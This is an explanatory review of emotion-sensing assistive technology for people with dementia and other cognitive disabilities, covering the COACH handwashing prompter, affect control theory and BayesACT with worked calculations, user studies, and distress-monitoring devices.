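# Emotionally responsive AI assistants for people with cognitive disabilities

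## Who uses these assistants and how they read and express emotion

An affect-sensitive assistant is an assistive device or program that estimates how its user feels and changes its behaviour accordingly. "Affect" covers emotion and mood, both as a person feels them and as a person or device expresses them. For example, a woman with dementia is washing her hands. She has wet them and now stands at the running tap, doing nothing. The software has tracked her hands through a camera above the sink and can estimate fairly well which step comes next, but it must also choose a tone for its prompt. Joshi, König and colleagues (2017), in *Affectively Aligned Assistive Technology for Persons with Dementia*, list some possible prompts: "I think you should use the soap now", the more deferential "Do you think you should use the soap now?", or a short lecture on why washing matters. She may be confused,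 frightened, annoyed with the machine, or just enjoying the warm water, and a prompt that helps in one of these cases could make her walk away in another.

### The users

Cognitive disability is lasting difficulty with memory, attention, reasoning or understanding. Official definitions vary in breadth. According to *Data Guides* from the CDC, the US public-health agency, its telephone survey counts anyone who reports serious difficulty "concentrating, remembering, or making decisions". *Cognitive and learning*, a guide from the web-standards body W3C, also includes dyslexia and attention deficit disorder, and notes that often only some functions are impaired. Someone who cannot recall the next step in a task may therefore still follow a tone of voice perfectly well.

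Developers have most often had people with dementia in mind. Dementia affected 57 million people in 2021, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Dementia* (2026), and it gets worse over time. People forget recent events, then how to do familiar tasks, and they have trouble finding words and following a conversation. Emotion seems to be better preserved. *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* (2019) gives the example of a mother who may not recognise her son but remembers how being with him should feel.

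Dementia affects facial expression as well as speech, so the face is an imperfect substitute when speech fails. *Facial emotion expressivity in patients with Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease* found reduced facial expression in 14 of 24 people with Alzheimer's disease. Other researchers have found more facial movement than in healthy people, especially in reaction to sad material. Sooriyaarachchi and Jiang (2026), in *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment*, reviewed this work and found no consensus. They describe a spectrum, from flattened expression in some people to poorly controlled expression in others. *AI-Assisted Analysis of Spontaneous Affective Facial Responses for Cognitive Status Assessment* reports that the expressions of cognitively impaired older adults match the situation less well.

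People with dementia may also have anosognosia, which is unawareness of one's own deficits. *The association between anosognosia and neuropsychiatric symptoms in neurodegenerative dementias* (Gallingani, Tondelli and colleagues, 2025) gives estimates of 20% to 80% for people with Alzheimer's dementia and up to 75% for those with frontotemporal dementia. The Alzheimer's range is probably so wide because researchers assess awareness differently and study people at different stages. These estimates don't directly measure whether a person would notice a machine's mistake. A man who does not know that his memory is failing may dismiss a correct reminder, but he may also be unable to remember enough to dispute a false one.

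AAIDD's *Defining Criteria for Intellectual Disability*, from the American professional association for the field, requires significant limits in both intellectual functioning and everyday adaptive skills, beginning before age 22. The disability is not a progressive loss. About 85% of cases are mild, according to the American Psychiatric Association, so many of these users can say how they feel if the question is simple enough. The group is too varied to share a single pattern of facial expression. AAIDD's list of affected skills includes gullibility, and a confident wrong answer from an assistant is a bigger hazard for someone who has trouble being wary of others.

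Autism affects social communication, and some people who have both autism and an intellectual disability speak few words or none. Their faces, voices and gestures may not express feeling in ways that a stranger, or software trained on other people, would recognize. Such a user might notice at once that a device has broken a routine but have no easy way to report it.

Brain injury usually happens suddenly, and it can damage memory, speech, planning and emotional control in almost any combination. Prigatano and Sherer (2020), in *Impaired Self-Awareness and Denial During the Postacute Phases*, estimate that 20–25% of people with moderate to severe traumatic injury have clinically significant impaired self-awareness. Clinicians often describe these patients as bland or indifferent about a problem that is plain to everyone else. Other patients partly recognise the problem and get angry when anyone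 raises it, which Prigatano and Sherer class separately as denial. One way to test awareness is to watch the person do a task and count the mistakes they don't notice. Someone who misses many of their own mistakes may well miss the assistant's too, so their calm face is poor evidence that things are going well.

### The devices

Prompting systems talk a person through a task, as the handwashing assistant does. Companion robots offer company and sometimes suggestions. Wearable wristbands record pulse, skin temperature and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweat, while wearable headbands record brain activity. Room sensors are mounted on walls and furniture.

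In *Healthy and Happy?*, Hartmann, Rubeis and Primc (2024) surveyed attempts to add emotion recognition to "ambient assisted living", the engineering term for homes that monitor people who need care. They found only 15 papers up to October 2023. One team fitted a couch with proximity sensors that detect how people sit and move, and connected it to a lamp that adjusts the lighting accordingly. Another proposed wristbands for nursing-home residents, so that software could reschedule group activities to suit the group's mood. A third built a robot the size of a vacuum cleaner that suggests going out or meeting people, and informs caregivers about low mood or "strange behaviour" such as staying in bed too long.

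Chatbots based on language models are the newest type, and many have no emotion sensor and work from the user's words instead. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied 45 people with cognitive impairment, interviewing 31 of them directly and caregivers or doctors for the other 14. About half had used medical question-answering assistants, and 15 had used conversational training exercises. Another use was emotional companionship, and the 12 people who had talked to chatbots designed for it mostly had mild impairments or lived alone. The designer of an older prompting system can listen to every recorded sentence before a user hears it, but nobody can review all of a language model's answers in advance. Meng and colleagues point out that users also have difficulty checking these answers, which are fluent.

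### The loop

Although these devices look different, they mostly run the same loop. They sense a signal, infer a state, choose a response, and observe the result. *Relational Approach to Knowledge Engineering for POMDP-based Assistance Systems* (2012) describes an example that doesn't involve emotion. Someone playing an older adult with dementia walked up to the sink, and the software prompted him to get soap. When the camera images showed that he had it, the software prompted him to turn on the tap, and so on through drying his hands. An affect-sensitive assistant applies the same loop to the user's feelings.

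Sensors don't always capture the signals used to detect emotion. Automated face analysis is sensitive to head pose, camera angle and anything that covers the face, so it may work poorly when people look down to wash their hands. A wristband can't collect data about someone who has left it on the bedside table.

Inference is a matter of probabilities. The software assigns a probability to each state the user might be in and revises it with every new signal. Some invented numbers show how this goes wrong. Suppose the software starts with even odds that the woman at the sink is distressed. Its designers fitted it to people who frown in 60% of camera checks when distressed and in 20% when calm. A check finds no frown. The revised probability of distress is

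0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 1/3,

so the estimate now leans towards calm. But suppose that illness has stilled her face, and that she frowns in 10% of checks when distressed and 5% when calm. The same sum then gives about 0.49, which is almost exactly where it started. Her blank face carries next to no information, and the software has treated it as reassurance. The arithmetic was fine; the 60% described other people.

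An assistant needs a rule for turning its estimate of the user's state into an action. The simulated handwashing assistant in Hoey, Schröder and Alhothali's *Affect Control Processes* (2013) used a simple rule, prompting the user when the estimated probability that she was aware of what she was doing fell below 0.4. Such a rule can fail even when the estimate is right. One robot in Hartmann and colleagues' survey responds to negative emotion by suggesting a book, some music or a glass of water, but a man grieving for his wife may want none of these.

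The assistant uses what the user does next as evidence of whether its last response worked, but it can wrongly credit itself. A user might reach for the soap because her daughter spoke from the doorway, not because of the prompt. Or she might have already rinsed, and rinse again only because the assistant wrongly told her to. Her compliance would then look like success, and nothing in this process would reveal the mistake unless she noticed it herself, which many of these users have difficulty doing.

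### What the software infers

To infer a state, the software needs some list or map of possible states. Most developers borrow one of two from psychology.

In the 1960s and 1970s, the psychologist Paul Ekman and his colleagues argued for basic emotion theory, which holds that six emotions are universal: happiness, anger, fear, disgust, sadness and surprise. In their best-known experiment, people in New Guinea who had had little contact with Western culture matched photographs of faces to stories. Ekman thought the results supported the theory, though participants had some difficulty telling fear, surprise, anger and disgust apart. In 1978 Ekman and Wallace Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks expressions down into 46 "action units" of muscle movement and scores the intensity of each from 0 to 5. Raised cheeks together with pulled-up lip corners, for example, are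 associated with happiness. Software now does this scoring automatically, but inferring a feeling from the muscle movements still depends on the theory. Critics have disputed that inference for decades, since one person may smile in several quite different states. Hartmann and colleagues add that Ekman's own group later accepted more variation between people and cultures than it had first proposed, but that most developers in their survey did not account for this change.

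James Russell, a critic of Ekman's theory, arranged feelings on a valence-arousal circle, which psychologists call the circumplex model of affect. It places each feeling by how pleasant it is (valence) and how activated the person is (arousal). Excitement is pleasant and activated, contentment is pleasant and quiet, and sadness is unpleasant and quiet. Engineers find this convenient because two numbers are easier to estimate than a named emotion. But a carer would want to tell anger from fear, and the model puts both in the same quarter of the circle because both are unpleasant and highly activated. A frightened person may need the assistant to engage more, while an angry person may need it to be quiet.

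Russell meant the circle as a picture of how ordinary people organise their ideas about feelings, useful for interpreting what people say about their emotions, and not as a measuring instrument. Developers of monitoring systems have mostly replaced the words with skin conductance and pulse. Hartmann and colleagues object that these developers never justify the substitution, and that narrow objection seems clearly right.

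Whichever model it uses, a device measures signs of emotion, such as the position of a lip corner or a heart rate, and calculates the emotion from them. Some developers hope to make this more reliable by choosing signs that nobody can fake. One team that built sensor glasses treats the face as showing "apparent" emotions and bodily signals as showing the "real" ones. In *Cognitive, Emotion, and Affective Computing Accessibility*, a wiki page from a W3C working group, Mohamad argues for measuring the nervous system in disabled people whose faces, voices or gestures do not convey their feelings, on the grounds that its signals are authentic. This approach has some merit for a user with little facial movement, but an involuntary signal can still be ambiguous, since a heart can race from fear, delight or climbing stairs.

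An assistant can easily check its reading of most people's emotions by asking them. Sooriyaarachchi and Jiang note that self-report is the standard method even for pain, but that it works less well for people with cognitive impairments. The users who would benefit most from having their signs of emotion read are therefore often those whose readings are hardest to check. Two of the surveyed systems use more than bodily signs. One also uses information from the dialogue, and another lets users attach their own labels to situations, such as "happy" to watching television on Sunday.

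### Recognising, expressing and adapting

*Affective Computing for Late-Life Mood and Cognitive Disorders* (Smith, Storch and colleagues, 2021) defines affective computing as the development of systems that recognise, interpret, process and simulate emotion. This definition is standard, but a device can have some of these abilities without the others.

Recognising emotion means inferring it from signals, as a headband does when it classifies brain activity as pleasant or unpleasant. Such a device may do nothing further with the result; only seven of the 15 papers in Hartmann and colleagues' survey also proposed an intervention. Expressing emotion means producing a warm voice, a smile on a screen or a sympathetic sentence. A recorded prompt in a kind tone does this without detecting the user's mood, so it sounds the same however the user feels.

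Adapting expression to the user means changing the assistant's voice, face or wording to suit that person, which does not always require detecting their current emotion. Joshi and colleagues' design includes a profile from an interview, so the assistant could address a retired manager deferentially without ever classifying his facial expressions. The expression can also come from a caregiver instead of the machine. *Preserving the self with artificial intelligence using VIPCare* (Francis and Ghafurian, 2024) describes a phone-based tool that supports caregivers in their own interactions with people who have dementia.

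Distinguishing how well an assistant reads emotion from how useful its responses are and how much people like it avoids much confusion about the evidence. An assistant may read emotion accurately but respond unhelpfully, and residents may love a robot that doesn't detect emotion at all.

### Four views of what the assistant should do

Joshi and colleagues want the assistant to match its manner to the user's sense of who they are, as does Hoey (2022) in *Emotional Identity in Assistive Technology for Aging*. Many developers of monitoring systems want the assistant to detect distress and respond by soothing the user or calling someone who can help. Critics want it neither to read nor to imitate emotion. Hartmann and colleagues, who focus on reading emotion, see no clear justification for tracking the feelings of people who cannot easily do without the device. A fourth view leaves the choice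 to the user, based on dignity of risk, the principle that disabled people should keep the freedom to take reasonable risks. Meng and colleagues cite this principle from earlier disability scholarship.

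## The case for matching the assistant's manner to the user's sense of self

In work with various colleagues, Hoey, a computer scientist, Francis, a sociologist, and Julie Robillard, who works in neuroethics, argue that many prompts fail because their tone doesn't fit the user's sense of self, even when they name the right step in clear words. Someone who ran an office for thirty years may refuse an order that another user would find reassuring. In the University of Waterloo's *Emotionally intuitive AI*, Hoey says that persuading people depends partly on "who they think they are in that moment". A person with Alzheimer's disease may think they are a manager at work or the mother of small children, even though everyone else in the room sees a patient.

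On this view, an assistant should aim for emotional alignment, in which it and its user share an emotional understanding of the situation and of each other.

### COACH, the earlier prompter

The argument grew out of work on COACH (Cognitive Orthosis for Assisting Activities in the Home), a system that mostly worked. It talks people with dementia through washing their hands and does not sense emotion. In *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing*, Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues (2008) report testing a version that tracked the user's hands and the towel with a ceiling camera. A professional actor recorded the prompts in the manner of a caregiver, and each prompt began with the user's name.

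The software chose its prompts with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). "Partially observable" means that the software can't observe the true state directly, such as whether the hands are clean, and has to estimate it from camera images. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken, so the software doesn't need the full history. The designers specify the possible states and actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the probability of each camera reading in each state, and a reward for good outcomes. With each image, the software updates its probabilities for the states and looks up the action with the highest expected total reward. COACH could wait, give a simple prompt, give a more specific one, add a video of the step, or call the caregiver.

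A POMDP's hidden state can also include facts about the person. COACH estimated how severe each user's dementia was and how responsive they were that day, judging by what they did after earlier prompts. Someone who ignored a spoken prompt would usually get a video prompt next.

Six care-home residents took part in the study, five with moderate dementia and one with severe. Each washed their hands once every weekday for eight weeks: two weeks without COACH, two with it, two without and two with. Practice alone would be unlikely to make performance rise and fall with the device. The five people with moderate dementia completed an average of 4.4 of the five steps without a caregiver's help when COACH was off, and 4.9 when it was on. Their exchanges with the caregiver fell from 1.7 to 0.6 per session.

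These averages combine very different individual results. Two of the five participants had needed almost no help to begin with. One woman went from about two exchanges per session to none, and a man went from about four to just over one. The woman with severe dementia completed a step after only five of 73 correct prompts.

The fifth person with moderate dementia, a woman of 89, is the most interesting for Hoey's argument. She could do nearly everything herself but kept leaving out the soap. When COACH prompted her to use it, she would often answer "No thank you, I don't want to", yet she responded when the caregiver asked. She had evidently heard and understood COACH's prompts. *Qualitative study of affective identities in dementia patients* (König, Francis and colleagues, 2017) suggests that COACH's fixed recordings may have had the wrong emotional tone for some users, who might find them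 too bossy or not firm enough.

That is a reasonable guess, but the 2008 study also supports more ordinary explanations. COACH gave 147 correct prompts and 152 wrong ones. Of the wrong prompts, 107 were to use the soap, and more than half of those came after people had finished washing. The designers had made the software's estimate that the job was done fade over time, so that it could recover from a mistake, but this led to wrong prompts for people who dried their hands slowly. One woman, when wrongly prompted, would ask what she had done and then tell COACH to "Shut up". Corrections for steps in the wrong order often came several seconds late. A more deferential voice would not have fixed any of these problems. The woman who refused the soap may have been willing to take instructions from people but not from a screen.

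### Affect control theory

To match a prompt to a person, software needs a way to calculate whether the two clash. Hoey and his colleagues took their method from affect control theory, which the sociologist David Heise developed to explain how people behave towards each other.

The theory describes every kind of person and act with an EPA profile, three numbers for how good (evaluation), powerful (potency) and active (activity) it seems. Researchers ask people to mark a point between pairs of opposites, such as "bad, awful" and "good, nice", and average the answers. The scales conventionally run from −4.3 to 4.3. In Canadian ratings a nurse is [1.65, 0.93, 0.34], which means quite good, a bit powerful and slightly active. A patient is [0.90, −0.69, −1.05] and a boss is [0.48, 2.16, 0.94]. Evaluation and activity correspond to valence and arousal. Adding potency can separate anger from fear,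 which the valence-arousal circle puts together, because an angry person generally feels stronger than a frightened one.

The theory treats an event as someone doing something to someone and represents it with nine numbers, three each for the actor, the behaviour and the recipient. Equations fitted to people's ratings of described events turn these into nine new numbers for how all three seem afterwards. A nurse who ignores a patient, for example, seems less nice and less powerful than nurses in general.

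Deflection measures the size of the change:

D = (f₁ − τ₁)² + (f₂ − τ₂)² + … + (f₉ − τ₉)²

Here each f is a number from the original profiles, and each τ is the matching number after the event. Because the differences are squared, one large violation counts for more than several small ones. *Affectively Aligned Cognitive Assistance Using Bayesian Affect Control Theory* (Lin, Czarnuch and colleagues, 2014) gives a deflection of over 15 for a nurse who ignores a patient and 1.5 for a nurse who comforts one.

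The theory's main claim is that people find deflection unpleasant and act to reduce it. Emotions signal this mismatch. Joshi and colleagues used the theory to predict what users would feel in several encounters. For example, a patient would feel contented when a nurse advises them, and a boss would feel self-conscious when a useless assistant begs them.

An assistant can run the same calculation in reverse, starting with two identities and finding the behaviour that produces the least deflection. König and colleagues did this for an assistant that the user sees as a nurse. The best behaviour towards a patient was [2.0, 1.5, 0.2], which they matched to "advise". Towards a boss it was [1.9, 0.6, −0.2], or "ask about something". The two behaviours are about equally kind, but the one towards the boss is much less powerful. Under the theory, the assistant would therefore say "Do you think you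 should use the soap now?" to one man and "I think you should use the soap now" to another.

König and colleagues present these simulations as validating their interviews, but they show only that the theory and the interviews agree. In the simulations, if a patient regards the assistant as a "do-nothing", the assistant causes the least deflection by ignoring him and giving no prompt. This meets everyone's expectations but leaves his hands unwashed, so an assistant can't aim at low deflection alone.

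Most emotional software uses appraisal theories to infer what people feel from their goals and how events affect them. Alzheimer's disease damages that kind of reasoning relatively badly. Another reason Joshi and colleagues chose affect control theory is that it relies on such reasoning less. A person with Alzheimer's might lose track of why she is at a sink but still feel that someone is talking down to her.

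### BayesACT

The original theory needs someone to specify each person's identity. BayesACT, which Hoey developed with Tobias Schröder and Areej Alhothali, treats the user's identity as part of the hidden state of a POMDP. It assigns probabilities to many possible EPA profiles for the user and updates those probabilities as the user acts. If the user moves briskly, more active identities become more likely. The software then works out which behaviour best fits the range of identities that remain plausible, and it can also account for practical goals such as clean hands.

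Lin and colleagues built a handwashing prototype on this basis. They replaced COACH's estimate of responsiveness with the current deflection and wrote rules for its effects. Under these rules, a high-deflection prompt will probably make a user who is on track lose awareness of what she is doing, and will leave a user who has already lost awareness stuck. A low-deflection prompt will probably get the stuck user moving again. Because the rules are the hypothesis itself and were not learned from users, a simulation that follows them will favour well-matched prompts whether or not real people respond better to them.

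The prototype's only sensor was a camera above the sink. The system estimated potency from the distance between the user's hands, since open postures tend to go with feelings of dominance, and activity from the speed of the hands. It did not measure evaluation, but Lin and colleagues suggested using facial expression or tone of voice for this in future.

The prototype expressed itself through 30 video clips of a virtual human, who gave six prompts in five styles each, such as "motherly", "bossy" and "bored". Lin and colleagues asked 27 people to rate the clips online, and the software played the clip of the right prompt whose ratings came closest to the target profile. The raters largely agreed on evaluation, or how good or nice a clip seemed, but agreed less on activity and potency. Lin and colleagues measured agreement as the ratio of the strongest pattern in the ratings to the next strongest,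 which was 8.5 for evaluation, 1.9 for activity and 1.5 for potency. With so little agreement on potency, one viewer may find a clip deferential and another may find it firm. This is a problem because advising a patient differs from asking a boss mainly in potency.

Malhotra (2016) studied the same question in a thesis, *Design and Study of Emotions in Virtual Humans for Assistive Technologies*. People of all ages first rated a female character who used facial expressions and gestures. Older people then rated male and female characters, with the focus on the characters' faces. In the first phase, too, people generally agreed on evaluation. The study measured how people interpreted handwashing prompts, not whether they would follow them.

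### A worked example

The project that joined COACH to BayesACT is called ACT@HOME. The University of Waterloo's *ACT@HOME* page gives the profiles behind its demonstration videos:

| Identity | Evaluation | Potency | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elder | 1.67 | 0.01 | −1.03 |
| Lonesome elder | −0.64 | −0.43 | −1.81 |
| Assistant | 1.51 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Bossy assistant | −0.89 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

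The two assistants differ by 2.40 in evaluation, 0.01 in potency and 0.08 in activity. The squared distance between them is

2.40² + 0.01² + 0.08² ≈ 5.77,

and evaluation accounts for nearly all of it. In these ratings, being bossy makes an assistant much less nice and hardly any more powerful. The 5.77 is not a deflection, however. It compares two identities before either assistant has done anything, whereas deflection measures how an event changes impressions.

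The software needs the theory's equations to get from profiles to a prompt. These have many terms, but a much cruder rule can show the logic. Under this rule, the impression of the assistant after a prompt moves halfway from its own profile to the prompt's. The impression of the user also moves halfway towards the prompt, but only in evaluation, because bad treatment makes its target seem less worthy. The rule ignores any change in how the prompt itself seems.

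The assistant can ask a question, [1.9, 0.6, −0.2], or give a lecture, [−0.5, 0.7, 0.2]. Both profiles come from König and colleagues' simulations. If an ordinary assistant asks an elder a question, the gaps between the assistant and the question are 0.39, 0.09 and 0.65, and the gap in evaluation between the elder and the question is 0.23. Each impression moves by half the gap, and half a gap squared is a quarter of the gap squared, so the deflection is

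(0.39² + 0.09² + 0.65² + 0.23²) / 4 ≈ 0.16.

For the lecture it is

(2.01² + 0.19² + 0.25² + 2.17²) / 4 ≈ 2.21.

The assistant should ask. The same sums for the other pairs give:

| Assistant and user | Question | Lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant, elder | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| Assistant, lonesome elder | 1.76 | 1.04 |
| Bossy assistant, elder | 2.09 | 1.25 |
| Bossy assistant, lonesome elder | 3.69 | 0.08 |

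With the bossy assistant, the lecture becomes the better choice for the elder, because people don't expect a bossy assistant to ask nicely. The elder is the same as before, and almost all of the change in the assistant is in evaluation.

In practice the software can only estimate which user it is dealing with. Suppose it gives an 80% probability to "elder" and 20% to "lonesome elder". For the ordinary assistant, the question's expected deflection is 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 1.76 = 0.48, against 1.98 for the lecture. The question remains the better choice until the probability of "elder" falls to about 26%.

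The table also shows a moral problem with this rule, which makes a lecture the best match for someone who thinks badly of herself. The full theory also tends to confirm what people already feel, including when they feel worthless. A designer could rule out unpleasant prompts, but would then be admitting that a good assistant should sometimes contradict its user's sense of self.

Lin and colleagues' prototype was less harsh. They tested it twice with an actor washing her hands. In one test the software began with a profile close to "elder", and the actor moved quickly with her hands well apart. In the other it began with "lonesome elder", and she moved more slowly with her hands closer together. The prompts were about equally pleasant in both tests. As the theory predicts, those for the more powerful user were less powerful (average potency 0.32, against 0.66) and livelier (average activity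 0.75, against 0.08).

The software's estimate of the lonesome elder also changed strangely. Her evaluation started at −0.64 but averaged 1.13 over the test, although the camera did not measure evaluation. The increase came through the theory's equations. The software could therefore have registered an improvement in a real user who still felt lonely and worthless.

### Evidence from residents, families and older adults

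König and colleagues interviewed 12 care-home residents with Alzheimer's disease, aged 63 to 96, and nine of their caregivers. The researchers asked about family, work and personal history, and showed videos of a virtual assistant giving prompts. They then chose a few identities for each resident and looked up each identity's EPA profile.

Much of the interview evidence supports the case for matching. A former chaplain kept bringing the conversation back to his hospital work when the interviewer tried to discuss other things. His daughter said he clashed with people who treated him like a child or told him what to do. The daughter of a former teacher thought her mother might accept the assistant as long as she didn't feel it was giving her orders. Residents with positive, powerful identities generally preferred subtle prompts, while those with weaker identity profiles did not mind a dominating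 style.

From these comments the team wrote prompts at five levels of potency. The most powerful is "Take the soap now", the middle one is "let's wash our hands", and the weakest mentions that there is some really nice soap, which might make the user's hands feel good. The weakest is also by far the longest, since it goes on to the towel, the tap and the flu season. Its length could be a serious drawback for someone who loses track of sentences, and the interviews can't show whether this outweighs any benefit of its deference.

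Some residents, who were highly educated or used to positions of power, also found a handwashing device condescending whatever its wording. One participant would have preferred help from a "real" person. An interviewer suggested presenting handwashing as a way to keep other people from getting sick. The son of another resident agreed, and wanted wording that wouldn't make his father feel that the device was there to help him. This might work, but it would disguise the assistant's purpose.

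Dosso, Bandari and colleagues (2022) tested the theory on a larger group in *User perspectives on emotionally aligned social robots for older adults*. Their online survey, mostly of Canadians, included 171 healthy older adults, 28 care partners and seven people with dementia. *Towards emotionally aligned social robots for dementia*, presented at an Alzheimer's conference the same year, covers the care partners and people with dementia. Respondents saw pictures and short descriptions of three pet-like robots: a plastic dog, a furry cat and MiRo-E, which combines features of several animals. They rated the robots and themselves on evaluation, potency and activity.

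The researchers calculated the squared distance between each person's profile and each robot's. The smaller the distance, the more likely people were to say that they would enjoy the robot, use it and find it useful. Distance explained 4.9% to 27.4% of the variation in these answers. The researchers also calculated the deflection that the theory predicts when "the robot assists me". Lower deflection went with a stronger belief that the robot would be useful, and deflection explained 7.8% to 15.7% of the variation.

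These results are encouraging for the theory, but some of what looks like emotional alignment may simply be liking the robot. Most people think well of themselves, so a robot they rate as bad or awful will be far from their own profile, and they won't expect to enjoy it either. Similarity is also an odd test of the theory, which recommends a less powerful manner towards a more powerful user. The deflection figures test the theory more directly, and they are modest. Nobody in the survey met a robot, and seven people are too few to say much about dementia.

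*Older adult perspectives on emotion and stigma in social robots* reports on workshops held by the same research group. Many participants agreed that a robot should match their own level of emotion, but they disagreed about how much emotion it should be able to show.

### The missing trial

The evidence so far does not show that a person with dementia is more likely to pick up the soap when the prompt matches her sense of self. COACH helped some users with dementia, but it did not adapt to their identities. The adaptive prototype worked with an actor, who in the project's videos is Luyuan Lin, the student who built it. Residents and their families gave opinions about a virtual assistant that they saw only in videos.

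In 2017, Joshi and colleagues planned to test the new assistant with users over the following two years. The ACT@HOME page lists papers on interviews, virtual humans and the prototype, but no such trial. Slides from a keynote on the theory, INSTICC's *ICT4AWE 2022 KS 4 Presentation*, still list ACT@HOME as current or ongoing work and describe it as a qualitative study of identities. No later trial of the adaptive prompter seems to have appeared. Most studies comparing adaptive and non-adaptive robots concern other designs.

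In the trial, each participant would use the same assistant, with prompts matched to their sense of self in some weeks and mismatched in others. Researchers would keep the prompts' length and timing equal and count the steps completed and the signs of distress. The alternating design of the 2008 study would suit this well, since it compares people with themselves.

### Can software know who someone thinks they are?

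Even a successful trial would depend on having the right profile. The case for matching assumes that the user's sense of self lasts while memory fades, and that somebody can find out what it is.

There is fairly good evidence that some sense of self persists in people with dementia. One woman in König and colleagues' study could not remember her children's names or exactly where in England she had lived, but she could still say that she got on well with her family, and the interviewers felt that a distinct character came through. *The Affective Self* (2020), by Francis, Hoey and two colleagues, used interviews to argue that people with dementia come to rely less on remembered facts and more on felt meanings when deciding what is going on and who to be. Another interview study, *Qualitative assessment of self-identity in people with advanced dementia*, found evidence of self-reference in people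 with moderate to severe Alzheimer's disease.

Care staff report something similar. One nursing-home resident, whom Francis and Ghafurian call Bonnie, had been a teacher. When a call bell went off in a bathroom, she took it for a pupil disrupting the class and told whoever had the bell to stand up. She was wrong about the bell, but she knew how a teacher handles disruption. A nurse who understood this would approach her differently from one who saw only confusion.

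None of these studies shows that a profile stays the same, though. König and colleagues interviewed people only once, for about 45 minutes, so they couldn't observe change. They also used caregivers to confirm the main identities, so some of the continuity they found may come from the caregivers' memories. They noted more loss of identity in the most impaired residents and cited earlier work in which identity changed dramatically as the disease progressed.

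Finding out the user's profile is even harder. König and colleagues gave every father in the study the same numbers, [1.84, 1.78, 0.02], including a man whose son described him as a self-centred loner who alienated himself from the family. That man's profile also includes "slob", which was his son's word, and he may have seen himself differently. Most of the ratings came from Ontario undergraduates in the early 2000s, who may not think of a housewife or an army officer the way a woman born in the 1920s does. König and colleagues reply that such ratings are usually stable over time and across age groups.

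Asking relatives to rate the person directly does not solve the problem. Francis and Ghafurian report that in an earlier study, self-ratings by people with dementia agreed only moderately with ratings by their family caregivers. The caregivers' ratings tended to reflect the person's role in the family, and Francis and Ghafurian considered the data largely unusable. For VIPCare, their phone tool for caregivers, they instead asked families for stories and drew the identities from them. This avoids some bias, but relatives still choose which stories to tell. Some staff also said that families can upset residents by expecting them to be who they were before the dementia.

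People also have several identities, which may call for very different treatment. Francis and Ghafurian's profile of a resident called Henry includes "Marine", at [1.84, 0.90, 1.81], and "homebody or hermit", at [−0.08, −1.50, −2.48]. The squared distance between the two is about 27.9, nearly five times the distance between the assistant and the bossy assistant. Averaging them would describe a mildly pleasant, slightly passive man, which fits neither identity. BayesACT keeps several possibilities open, which makes more sense, but the assistant then has to judge which one applies at a given time.

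In *Supporting identity and relationships amongst people with dementia*, Goodall, André and colleagues (2021) treat identity as something that people with dementia and their caregivers build together through shared activities. If they are right, who Henry is depends partly on who is with him, and a profile from last year's interview can only be a starting point.

VIPCare handles this uncertainty sensibly. For a former factory supervisor called Jack, it shows the caregiver the question, "How would you ask your supervisor to eat his meal?" If Jack ignores the request, the caregiver presses a button marked "Didn't work" and selects his reaction, and the software tries another identity, perhaps "father". Francis and Ghafurian have not yet evaluated whether this helps in practice. An assistant used at a sink without a caregiver would have to detect from the user's behaviour that it had assumed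 the wrong identity.

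## The case for detecting distress and acting on it

An assistant that adapts its tone to a retired teacher's sense of self may still fail to detect that her hip hurts. Many clinicians and developers worry most about this kind of failure. They argue that people who can't report pain, fear or agitation depend on others to notice, and that nobody can watch them all the time. They conclude that a device should monitor for these states and either respond itself or alert someone who can.

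### Why unnoticed distress does harm

People with moderate to severe dementia are frequently in pain. According to *Pain Cues in People With Dementia*, a 2025 scoping review, this pain often goes undetected and untreated because the person can't report it. *SynPain* (Taati, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) notes that experts recommend frequent pain assessment, but many care homes don't carry it out, partly because of the cost. Untreated pain may also lead to agitation or aggression, which staff can easily attribute to the dementia.

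In dementia care, "agitation" means speech, noises or movements that observers judge inappropriate, such as screaming, pushing or throwing things. It can start without warning, even when caregivers are watching closely. *Establishing the Foundations of Emotional Intelligence in Care Companion Robots* (Nyamathi, Dutt and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of US long-term care in which the odds of falling were 1.58 times as high for agitated residents as for other residents. Agitation may not have caused all of the extra falls, since an infection, for example, can make someone both agitated and unsteady.

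Caregivers suffer too. Nyamathi and colleagues report that relatives caring for someone with dementia are twice as likely to be depressed as other caregivers, and that the strain often leads to the person with dementia moving out of their home. They also see an advantage in a machine that can't become upset, because a caregiver's visible distress can worsen the distress of the person they care for. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor* (2026) reports that this pain also adds to the burden on paid staff.

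The main argument for detecting distress in autistic people is that many may be unable to say they are distressed. *Wearable Biosensing to Predict Imminent Aggressive Behavior in Psychiatric Inpatient Youths* (Imbiriba, Demirkaya and colleagues, 2023) reports that 30% to 40% of autistic youths speak few words or none, and that those who speak fluently often have little insight into their emotions. Their distress may not be visible either. *Beyond the Outburst*, a 2026 article on irritability in autistic adults, describes people whose bodies are highly aroused while they show no outward sign of it. Families who can't see an outburst coming may stop taking their child to places where one could happen.

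More staff would also help with most of these problems. The argument for a device is that it can keep monitoring overnight and may detect signals that people can't see.

### What monitoring systems do now

Back in 2021, Smith and colleagues listed agitation and pain among the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease that sensors might track through the voice, face and movements. Most of the 15 assisted-living systems that Hartmann and colleagues surveyed aim at emotion more generally. About half read facial expressions. Two read brain activity, and one analyses speech. The seven that also respond do so in very different ways:

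| System | What it senses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Home cameras | Facial expressions, daily activities | Notifies a relative or nurse |
| Couch | Posture and movement | Adjusts a lamp |
| Companion robot | Facial expressions | Imitates empathy |
| Nursing-home wristbands | Pulse, skin conductance, temperature, movement | Reschedules activities, informs caregivers |
| Glasses | Face, eye and head movements, pupils | Alerts the wearer by phone or computer |
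| Room sensors, a wearable and a small robot | Movement, pulse, skin conductance, temperature | Suggests ways to cope, informs caregivers |
| Wristband and robot with camera | Pulse for stress, face for emotion | Suggests a book, music or a glass of water |

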